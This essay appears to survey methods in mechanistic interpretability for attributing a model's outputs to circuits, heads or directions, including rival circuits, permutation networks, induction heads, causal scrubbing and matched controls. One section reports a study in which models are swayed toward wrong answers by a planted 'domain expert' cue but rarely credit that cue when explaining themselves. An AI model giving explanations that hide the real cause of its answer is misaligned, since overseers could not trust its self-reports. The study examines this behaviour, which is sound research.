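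Before attributing an output to a circuit, one should at least check that the circuit reproduces it on the same prompt, with roughly the same probabilities. This check is easy, but passing it doesn't show that the circuit caused the output. A single prompt gives only one output to match, so more rival circuits will match it than would match a whole dataset. An investigator who searches for a circuit on a single prompt will have even more rivals to choose from.

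### Which attributions survive

Suppose three circuits pass the tests for a behaviour. One contains components a and b, another a and c, and the third a and d. All three support the claim that a is needed. Whether a researcher concludes that b is needed depends on which circuit they happened to find. All three also support the weaker claim that the behaviour needs a together with at least one of b, c and d.

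Keeping only the connections that all circuits share can discard too much. In the largest Pythia model, connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while connections found in most conditions recovered nearly all of it. Some connections seem to be interchangeable, so the model needs one from a group, but it doesn't matter which.

Claims about broad roles, such as "the model used its copying heads", are much safer than claims about particular connections, such as "the answer depended on this connection". The copying task has a well-known two-step mechanism, in which some heads mark each word with the word before it and later heads use the marks to find and copy what came next. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism was in the core common to all conditions. But most of the connections found in only one band didn't reappear when the researchers ran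 the search again on that band.

Repeating a search is a simple way to find out which kind of claim one has. Makou and colleagues recommend running several extractions and keeping the connections that most of them select. In important cases, a search with an overlap penalty is worth adding, because ordinary repetitions may keep finding similar circuits. However, neither procedure can show that every adequate circuit has been found, so "every circuit we found contains a" is a weaker claim than "every adequate circuit contains a".

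Even if every adequate circuit did contain component a, that would show only that the network needs it to do the task under a certain kind of ablation, not what it did on one prompt. Head 7 in layer 10 is part of a chain common to all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits, yet it normally pushes against the right answer. Finding out how it affected a particular output of "Mary" requires measuring it in that run.

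Rival circuits do limited harm to attribution because they don't change what any head wrote in the ordinary run. An investigator can measure a head's effect in the original model without deciding which circuit is correct. But rival circuits are a serious problem for anyone who skips that measurement and argues that a component caused the output because it belongs to "the" circuit for that behaviour.

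### Whether one usable circuit is enough

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to control it. Wu and colleagues had defended directions found by DAS on similar grounds, saying they remained useful for prediction and control even if they used dormant pathways.

For some purposes, either of Chen and colleagues' circuits will do. An engineer can use either as a smaller network that completes the Mary sentences, or remove either to disable the behaviour if the damage to other behaviours is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues caution that success on a chosen measure doesn't show when the method will keep working elsewhere. A circuit found using one name order may poorly describe how the model handles the other.

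Two circuits can predict a model's answer equally well but involve different connections. Knowing that both circuits are useful therefore isn't enough to support an attribution claim, because it doesn't show which connections produced the answer.

Méloux and colleagues also compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Circuits 1 and 2 make the same predictions only for tests that silence everything else, so it still makes sense to ask which one the model used. If circuit 1 describes what the model does, cutting a connection found only in circuit 1 should usually change the model's logits, while cutting one found only in circuit 2 should not. Researchers can make both cuts on the prompt in question, as long as they also look for components that compensate.

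## Mechanisms that nobody thought to test

Cutting connections can help an investigator decide between circuit 1 and circuit 2 because somebody has described both, but it doesn't test for a third mechanism that nobody has proposed. Attributing an output to a component requires ruling out other sources, and the real source may be missing from the list of hypotheses.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often compare the available hypotheses and accept the one that explains the evidence best. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is true, one must also believe that the truth was probably among the hypotheses people thought of, and ranking those hypotheses provides no evidence for that.

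Suppose two mechanisms seem equally likely to have produced an output, and the experimental results are ten times as probable under the first as under the second. If there are no other possibilities, the first has a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Now suppose a third mechanism, which nobody has described, was initially as likely as each of the other two, and the results are as probable under it as under the first. The probability of the first falls to 10/21, or 48%, although it is still ten times as probable as the second. In practice, nobody can estimate these numbers for an undescribed mechanism, because nobody can work out what it predicts.

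Peter Lipton replied that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably. But they rank them using background theories, including theories of what their instruments measure, and they accepted those theories by the same kind of inference. If the background theories came from bad lots, the rankings would be unreliable too. This reply works better against general scepticism about science than in a young field such as interpretability, which has few settled background theories.

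Kyle Stanford gave the worry a historical basis in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for instance, proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds particles that form the same part in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from material passed down by their ancestors. If scientists have often missed such alternatives, we should expect them to be missing some now.

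Some critics answer that modern research communities are larger and more varied than Darwin's circle and so miss less. Stanford has responded that professional science also rewards caution, which may narrow the search. Others point out that new theories often keep much of what they replace, so scientists who miss the right theory can still be right about a lot. Stanford accepts that elimination works when we have good reason to think we have listed all the plausible candidates. Unlike a mechanic diagnosing a car that won't start, an interpretability researcher may or may not have such a reason.

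Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. An algorithm that provably solves a network's task is only a how-possibly explanation until there is evidence that the network runs it.

### Multiplying permutations

The clearest example in interpretability comes from very small networks trained to multiply permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. The product xy is the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing y and then x. The network receives x and y and must pick xy from the 120 possible answers. In one version of the task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests them on the remaining 8,640, so a network that only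 memorised its training pairs would fail.

The networks have one hidden layer, often of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and passes the sum through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that writes the elements of a group as matrices. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, then ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), so one can multiply permutations by multiplying matrices. They proposed that the network does this in three steps:

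1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For every possible answer z, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy, so the algorithm would work. To show that a network uses it, the researchers examined one closely. Two families of matrices, one of which records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers discarded the rest of the logits, the error on the test set fell by 70%. They could also extract the matrix ρ(xy) from the hidden layer. Removing the main directions that carried it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) alone had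 no effect.

This is better evidence than most circuits have. It includes an algorithm with a proof, close agreement with the weights, and ablations that hurt performance only where they should. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures and concluded that all their networks used the algorithm.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and concluded instead that each neuron helps rule out answers.

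Suppose a neuron checks whether xy moves object 5 to place 1. Since y acts first, object 5 ends up in place 1 only if y moves it to the place from which x fills place 1. If the five places are assigned the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron adds the value of the place from which x fills place 1 and subtracts the value of the place to which y moves object 5.

| y moves object 5 to | x fills place 1 from | Sum | After the ReLU | Object 5 ends in place 1 |
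|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 3 | Place 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Place 4 | Place 2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Place 2 | Place 4 | −4 | 0 | No |

Whenever the neuron is active, object 5 is not in place 1, so the network can raise the scores of all the other answers. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects the case in the last row. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any permutation. The 120 permutations fall into five sets of 24, called cosets, according to which place's object they move to place 1. The neuron treats all members of a coset alike.

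In 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99.2% of neurons gave more uniform values within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations. For most neurons, the values within cosets were almost perfectly uniform. Stander and colleagues then tested predictions specific to their account. Swapping the weights for x and y reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced it to 0%, but reversing both sets left it at 100%, as it should if only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to the last row of the table as well, reduced the loss by a factor of about five million.

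They also explained why the first account had fit the evidence so well. If a neuron's values are constant on cosets, its weights will concentrate on a few families of matrices. If the network scores an answer by how many cosets it shares with xy, its logits will correlate with the traces. So the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues found would appear whether or not the network multiplied any matrices. Their ablations identified the directions that mattered but did not show what the ReLU had computed to produce the values along them.

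### An account that was meant to settle it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had described single neurons correctly and had missed how the neurons work together. (Wilson Wu, who led this study, is not the Wu who defended DAS.) They found that the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. They call this a ρ-set. For five objects, the simplest useful one has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points b and b′, and together they compute

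$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(g)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big], \qquad g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$$

where a is a fixed vector and g leaves everything in place only if z is the right answer.

The equilateral triangle shows why this works, with permutations of three objects acting on its three corners. The dot product of two different corners is −½, and that of a corner with itself is 1. For the right answer, g moves nothing, so every active neuron adds half its activation to the score. Pairs with b = b′ would subtract from the score, but the ReLU makes them zero. For a wrong answer, g moves some corners, and an active neuron subtracts its full activation if g moves its b′ onto b. This happens for at least one active neuron unless a happens to treat some corners alike, so the right answer gets a higher score.

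This account implies both of the earlier findings. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw their networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the first family has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the second has ten points and needs 100 neurons.

The interventions that had supported cosets were less decisive than they looked, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be true and got results in the same direction. The coset account also doesn't narrow down the weights enough. Many choices of weights make a neuron's sum zero at the right times, but some of them would also make it nearly zero at the wrong times, which would ruin the network's performance.

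The new account is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks, although every network showed both of the earlier patterns. In some of the remaining networks, the vector a differs between neurons, and in some, pairs of points are missing. Those networks also solve the task, but nobody has fully described how.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the dispute as a choice between theories. They recommend judging explanations by properties such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and how hard they are to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They think proofs of performance, which Jaburi had helped develop for these networks, are a promising way to combine several of these virtues. With such a list, researchers might have moved from the first two accounts to the third sooner. Van Fraassen's objection still applies,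 though, because the virtues only rank explanations that somebody has already written down.

As with rival circuits, the dispute doesn't change what any single neuron contributed to the score of a particular answer, but it would have overturned the claim that the neuron helped multiply two matrices.

### Induction heads

The second case involves language models, and its rival mechanism depends on components that earlier researchers had not identified as a group. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most of this ability might come from induction heads, which perform the second step of the copying mechanism described earlier. When a token appears again, an induction head looks back to the token that followed it last time and makes the model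 more likely to predict that token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports results from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 attention head ablations. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point where in-context learning suddenly improved. Architectural changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some induction heads in larger models also did more abstract pattern matching, so it was plausible that induction heads could do much more than copy.

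Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational in large ones, and they warned of possible confounds.

A year later, two other teams described function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of certain attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding a function vector to the model's activations on a different prompt often makes the model perform the task, even when that prompt contains no useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call the heads that carry these vectors FV heads and compare them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

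They gave each head two scores. The induction score is how much attention the head pays, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, to the token that an induction head would look for. For the FV score, they took prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, set the head to its average output for the task, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose:

$$S_{FV} = p(\text{right} \mid \text{shuffled, head set to task average}) - p(\text{right} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

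In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, the top FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV.

That overlap made earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared any head in the top 2% by FV score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

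Suppose, for example, that removing ten induction heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, but two of them are also FV heads, and removing the other eight lowers it by only 2 points. The ten heads matter as a set, but most of the effect comes from the two that are also FV heads, so the 30-point drop doesn't by itself show that induction matters.

The disagreement also depends on what one measures. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, which is consistent with the original hypothesis, although the difference shrank as models grew.

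Timing could not have separated induction heads from function vector (FV) heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and FV heads after about 16,000, but many FV heads had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models learn the FV mechanism later. If so, the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw could be due to induction heads even if a finished model relies mostly on another mechanism.

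The newer comparison somewhat favors FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose FV heads for their effect on tasks like the ones in the final test, but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for choosing and testing, which prevents a head from scoring well because of one particular task but doesn't remove this advantage. Sparing the top FV heads may also have left in place the components best able to compensate for missing induction heads. And there may be a third kind of head that nobody has defined yet.

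### What the heads did on one prompt

Suppose a prompt lists English words with their French translations, including "sea" and "mer", and ends with "sea" again. An induction head can produce "mer" by copying it from the list. If the prompt instead ends with "cat", which is not in the list, there is no "chat" to copy, so a more likely source of "chat" is a head that represents the task of translation, perhaps together with an induction head that does a looser kind of matching.

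Induction heads can complete the first prompt, but this does not establish that they did. FV heads may also have been active, and the model may already be able to translate "sea" into French, using the list only to identify the task. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation results don't settle the question because they are averages over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. They make FV heads the better guess for an unseen word in a large model. To explain one answer, a researcher would have to measure both kinds of head on that prompt and check for backup heads.

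### Whether a finite list of parts is enough

Neural networks may seem to escape van Fraassen's objection. Darwin could not list everything inside a cell, but GPT-2 Small is known to have exactly 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight, can make exact observations, and can intervene wherever they like. An investigator can ablate each head in turn. The direct contributions of all components add up exactly to the logits, so if the listed heads account for the whole logit difference between two names, no unlisted head can have contributed directly. In the case of the forged cheque, this is like having a complete list of everybody who could have touched the chequebook.

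The 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, which is too many to test, and each set could be a mechanism that no single ablation reveals. If directions in activation space also count as components, there are infinitely many components, even in two dimensions.

Even a complete list of parts and groups would not describe what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them. The best evidence comes from the permutation networks, where researchers could see all 128 neurons and run all 14,400 possible inputs but still lacked the missing explanation. In language models, a researcher who ablated every head but recorded only the loss at two positions would have had no reason to group the FV heads together.

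Whether the objection applies therefore depends on the wording of the attribution. It does not apply to "This head directly added 2 to the logit of 'Mary'", because the calculation has a term for every alternative. It does apply to "The model answered 'Mary' because this head recognised the indirect object", since the alternatives are all the other things the head might have been doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Even if they are right, researchers cannot conclude from this that they have found that explanation.

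### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

An investigator can sometimes detect that a mechanism is missing from an explanation without being able to name it. A circuit that fails the completeness test is missing something, and large error nodes in an attribution graph suggest a similar gap. But a mechanism that is inactive on every test prompt will go undetected.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. It asks which activations one should be able to exchange between inputs if the hypothesis is true:

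1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram that states what information each important component carries. Everything else counts as unimportant.
2. Starting from the output and working backwards, replace each important component's activation with its activation on another input for which that information is the same.
3. Replace each unimportant activation with its value on an input chosen at random.
4. Measure the average performance of the scrubbed model.

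Researchers often report the result as a share of the model's performance, relative to a baseline in which they shuffle its outputs among the inputs:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{scrubbed} - \text{shuffled}}{\text{model} - \text{shuffled}}$$

Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative. Half the reviews contain "great" and half contain "dull", and in some of each, "not" comes before the adjective. Head A detects which adjective is present, head N detects "not", and a later MLP combines their signals. The network labels every review correctly. A researcher who has not noticed N proposes that A alone determines the label.

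To scrub a review containing "great", we take A's activation from another review containing "great", which changes nothing, and N's activation from a random review. If 10% of reviews contain "not", the label stays right when the original and random reviews both contain "not" or both lack it, which happens 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Shuffled labels would be right 50% of the time, so the hypothesis recovers 32 of the 50 percentage points above chance, or 64%.

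| Reviews containing "not" | Accuracy after scrubbing | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% |

The missing 36% in the second row shows that the hypothesis has left something out, even if nobody suspects head N. In the third row, the hypothesis recovers 96%, but if the review in question says "not great", the scrubbed model gets it wrong 99% of the time. Anybody who relied on the 96% to credit that label to A alone would almost certainly be wrong. If no review in the dataset contains "not", the hypothesis recovers everything.

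A hypothesis can also score high without being detailed. One that treats the entire network as a single step explains nothing, yet it recovers 100% because it permits no replacement that could hurt performance. As with faithfulness scores, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

### Predicting new cases

Researchers can also predict what the model will do in cases they didn't use to form the hypothesis. The researcher who credits head A should predict that the model will label "not great" as positive, and one trial would prove them wrong. A correct prediction is most convincing when it would have been unlikely to come true if the hypothesis were false, as with the absolute-value test on the permutation networks.

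That test also calls for caution, because a similar result appeared in a network where the coset account fails. Researchers will find it hard to choose a case on which two hypotheses disagree when they have thought of only one. An adversarial search, like the one that exposed failures in the published Mary circuit, relies less on researchers thinking of alternatives, but it can only find differences between the explanation's outputs and the model's.

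The outputs of the permutation networks cannot distinguish the three accounts, because all three predict the right answer for all 14,400 pairs and the networks give it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which it also matches the model's intermediate steps. Behavioural testing could not have established explanatory faithfulness here.

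### Proofs that limit the remainder

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a stricter method. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. It then calculates an upper limit, ε, on how far the real network could fall short of that margin. The real network must be right whenever

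$$\tilde f(xy) - \max_{z \neq xy}\tilde f(z) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

where f̃ is the idealised network's score. If the margin is 5 and ε is 3, the real network must give the right answer. If ε is 6, the program makes no promise.

Running all the inputs would also prove the accuracy, without any explanation, so a proof supports an explanation only if it takes less work than running them all. The ρ-set account meets this condition because its symmetry gives every input the same margin, which one run of the idealised network can find. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

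In 100 networks trained on five objects, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The ρ-set account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others, averaging 50.4%. The average was 91.7% for the 55 networks in which the researchers found no departure from their account.

A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset explanation into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A successful proof also doesn't rule out other explanations, because a different one might lead to an equally short proof. Even with these tiny networks, the method gave no guarantee about half the time. Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, and limits on the difference between a model and its idealised version would probably be too loose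 to guarantee anything.

Where it works, the method can limit the effect of unknown mechanisms, which the others cannot do, because ε covers everything the explanation omits, including mechanisms nobody has thought of. If a pair of inputs has a margin of 5 and an ε of 3, nothing in the remainder can have overturned the answer, so the described mechanism was enough to secure it. The remainder may also have been enough by itself. To find out, an investigator would have to remove the described mechanism and rerun the pair.

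## Controls that separate a real attribution from a generic effect

Removing a mechanism and rerunning the model can mislead, because a large change to a network's activations may alter the output regardless of what those activations represent. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain direction in the activations represents the user as a child. The researcher erases the direction on one prompt, and the answer changes. The answer may have depended on that representation, or the erasure may have disrupted something the model needs to write any answer.

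Even in that case, the direction passes the but-for test, just as a house fire would not have happened without oxygen. But the claim that the model answered this way because it took the user for a child may still be false.

Researchers can guard against this mistake with a matched control. They repeat the intervention with something that resembles the component in every respect likely to affect the output, but lacks the information the component is supposed to carry. The evidence for the claim is the difference between the two effects:

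$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{component}) - \Delta(\text{control})$$

### An expert who names the wrong answer

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied such controls to models' explanations of their own answers. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They answered each question once as written and once with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" added, where X was always a wrong option.

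Without this cue, the models chose that option about 22% of the time. The cue raised the rate by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. The models then completed the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations credited the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases respectively. The figure was 1.4% in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which followed the cue less often.

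These explanations leave out the main cause of many of the answers, but that doesn't show how the models produced the explanations. A model may have made up a reason based only on its answer, or the cue may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it.

To investigate, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer in the prompt fixed at X and compared a cue naming X with a cue naming another wrong option, X′. The effect of an intervention is how far it moves the probabilities for the explanation's first token towards what they would be under the other cue:

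$$\Delta = \frac{(p^{*} - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}$$

Here p is the distribution in the ordinary run, p* the distribution after the intervention, and p′ the distribution when the cue names X′. The vector u is the difference between the log-probabilities under the two cues. A Δ of 1 means the intervention has as much effect as changing the cue.

### Components that matter for any text

A common kind of evidence is that a few components account for most of an effect. In earlier work with a different version of the cue, the top 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. That was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types in the same layers recovered, so the method can locate a strong effect.

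On the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as the random ones. But some components matter for producing any fluent text, and they would rank highly whether or not they carried the cue. Eftekharizadeh therefore required the ratio to reach 2 on a separate set of questions, and the average effect to be at least twice its standard deviation. The result missed both thresholds, with a ratio of 1.85 and an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations.

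This failure mostly shows that the effect was too small to locate reliably. The chosen components still recovered nearly twice as much as the random ones. The control also matched components by layer and type but not by general importance, so it couldn't fully test the alternative explanation.

### Donors that carry different cues

Activation patching provides a second kind of evidence. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered into the run in which it explained the answer. The patch had a Δ of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. It looks as if the copied activations carried the cue into the explanation.

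The control was a donor run with the other cue. If the explanation responds to what the activations say about the cue, the two donors should have different effects. One can split the result into a generic part G, which both donors share, and a cue-specific part C:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

The second donor had a Δ of 0.189, so G was about 0.19 and C was about −0.003. Nearly the whole effect came from a misalignment in which the patch placed activations from the cue's words at positions that belonged to other words.

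Eftekharizadeh corrected this by comparing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, and C was then −0.0009, indistinguishable from zero. The corrected patch had no detectable generic effect either. The paper describes that effect as clearly nonzero, but the interval in its appendix runs from −0.050 to 0.035. A sham version, in which the expert recommended an option that didn't exist, had a generic effect of −0.053 but no cue-specific effect. With only 40 questions, the experiment could have missed a cue-specific effect about 2% as large as the natural effect.

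### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third kind of evidence is a direction from which one can read the cue. Eftekharizadeh fitted such directions as follows:

1. Run each question with both cues and subtract one activation from the other at the position where the model is about to answer.
2. Fit a vector for every option letter, so that the vector for X′ minus the vector for X predicts this difference.
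3. For each new question, use the resulting direction from X to X′.
4. While the model explains its answer, either erase the activation's extent along that direction or replace it with the value it has under the other cue.

In the three main models, the fitted vectors explained 94% to 97% of the variation in activation differences on new questions. A high score shows that the activations contain the cue, but not that the explanation depends on it. Llama-3.2-1B scored almost the same as the larger Llama model, even though it followed the cue less than half as often.

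There were two controls, each with three random versions. One was a random direction drawn to match the general geometry of the model's activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option letters separately for each training question and then ran the same fitting procedure.

The largest effect came from erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B:

| Direction erased | Typical size of the edit, relative to the first row | Effect, as a share of changing the cue |
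|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real cue | 1 | 0.28% |
| Random, with matching geometry | About 1.9 | −0.10% to −0.03% |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.83 to 1.04 | 0.17% to 0.22% |

A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would have concluded that the effect was specific to the cue, because the cue direction had a larger effect every time, even though the random direction made a larger edit. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that a control reproduce less than half of an effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval, so the result failed.

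The control may be stricter than it looks, because erasing a scrambled direction may also delete some information about the cue. A scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of the differences between activations under two cues, and the fitted vectors account for about 95% of those differences. It therefore lies mostly in the part of activation space that distinguishes one cue from another. If erasing it does delete cue information, the comparison is a better test of whether this particular direction is special than of whether information about the cue matters. The cue direction had a larger effect than every scrambled version, and the difference was clear in two of the three cases.

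The evidence from the two Qwen models was even weaker. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither intervention on the cue direction had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the value along that direction had a statistically detectable effect of about 0.01%, but this also failed the test.

### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the others, under the same rules, and it passed on one of the two interventions. Replacing the value along the cue direction had an effect of 0.047%, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of that effect.

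However, the replacement changed the activation about three times as much along the cue direction as along the scrambled ones, and about twelve times as much as along the random ones. All the directions have length 1, but the size of an edit depends on how far the activation moves along them. A direction fitted to the difference between two cues will capture more of that difference than the others. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equal edits would raise the scrambled directions' share to about 40% to 65%, which is close to or above the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the passed test and the imbalance, and leaves an experiment with equal edits to future work.

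Every result in the study also has a confound, because the answer in the prompt is always X. Changing the cue from X to X′ therefore makes the expert disagree with the answer as well as name a different option. A model might respond to the disagreement without keeping track of which option the expert named.

Results from the same model also show why it matters to fix the analysis in advance. Erasing the cue direction had a clear effect of 0.18% on a smaller set of questions used to prepare the experiment, but on the test questions the effect was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

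### Why a failed control doesn't refute the claim

When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes "not established", because each experiment tests one kind of intervention at particular places in the network, and the cue may influence the explanation by another route. In the direction experiments, the edit affects a single position in layer 2 or 3, where the cue was easiest to read. The expert's sentence stays in the prompt, so attention heads can still read it while the model writes its explanation.

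There is also evidence that some information about the cue reaches the explanation. When Eftekharizadeh changed the cue in the prompt but kept the answer the same, the probabilities for the explanation's first token shifted slightly, by 0.074 nats on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The experiments failed to identify which components carry this information, and they can't show whether it concerns the option named or the expert's disagreement.

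### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The controls so far use other parts of the same model. Another control is to apply the whole method to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

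Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They found several directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but even random weights usually turn different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors tend to appear in positive reviews.

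They propose running the same method on many randomised networks and counting how often the result is at least as good as the one from the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

T_obs is the score from the trained network, T_b is the score from randomised network b, and B is the number of randomised networks. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised versions, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised versions.

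With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value of p̂ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. Dividing that threshold by 12 to correct for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 randomised networks. Without a correction, the chance that at least one layer passes by luck grows with the number of layers tested, which is a milder form of the salmon's problem.

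A baseline with random weights tests the attribution method more than any one attribution. A randomly weighted network has no meaningful reason to answer "Mary", so there is no output to compare. A result that passes this test shows that training put something into the activations, but not that the model used it on a given prompt. Méloux and colleagues themselves call this baseline "a very low bar".

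More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which causal questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error on those questions. Researchers should also report their uncertainty about it, as clinical researchers do with confidence intervals. If several explanations have equally low error, the reported uncertainty should cover all of them.

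The effect of an ablation on one prompt is exact, so the uncertainty about a single output is mostly about how to interpret that effect. Méloux and colleagues likewise say that the effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, but the claim that the mechanism resides in the component is not.

### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Circuits need a baseline too. If a circuit reproduces 90% of a model's performance, the result means little unless a random circuit of the same size reproduces much less. Similarly, if removing the circuit ruins performance, the result means little unless removing a random circuit of the same size does much less damage. Chen and colleagues' rival circuits for the Mary task lacked this comparison.

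In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the right circuit was known. The others were the Mary circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that completes a range of years such as "from 1973 to 19…", and one that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

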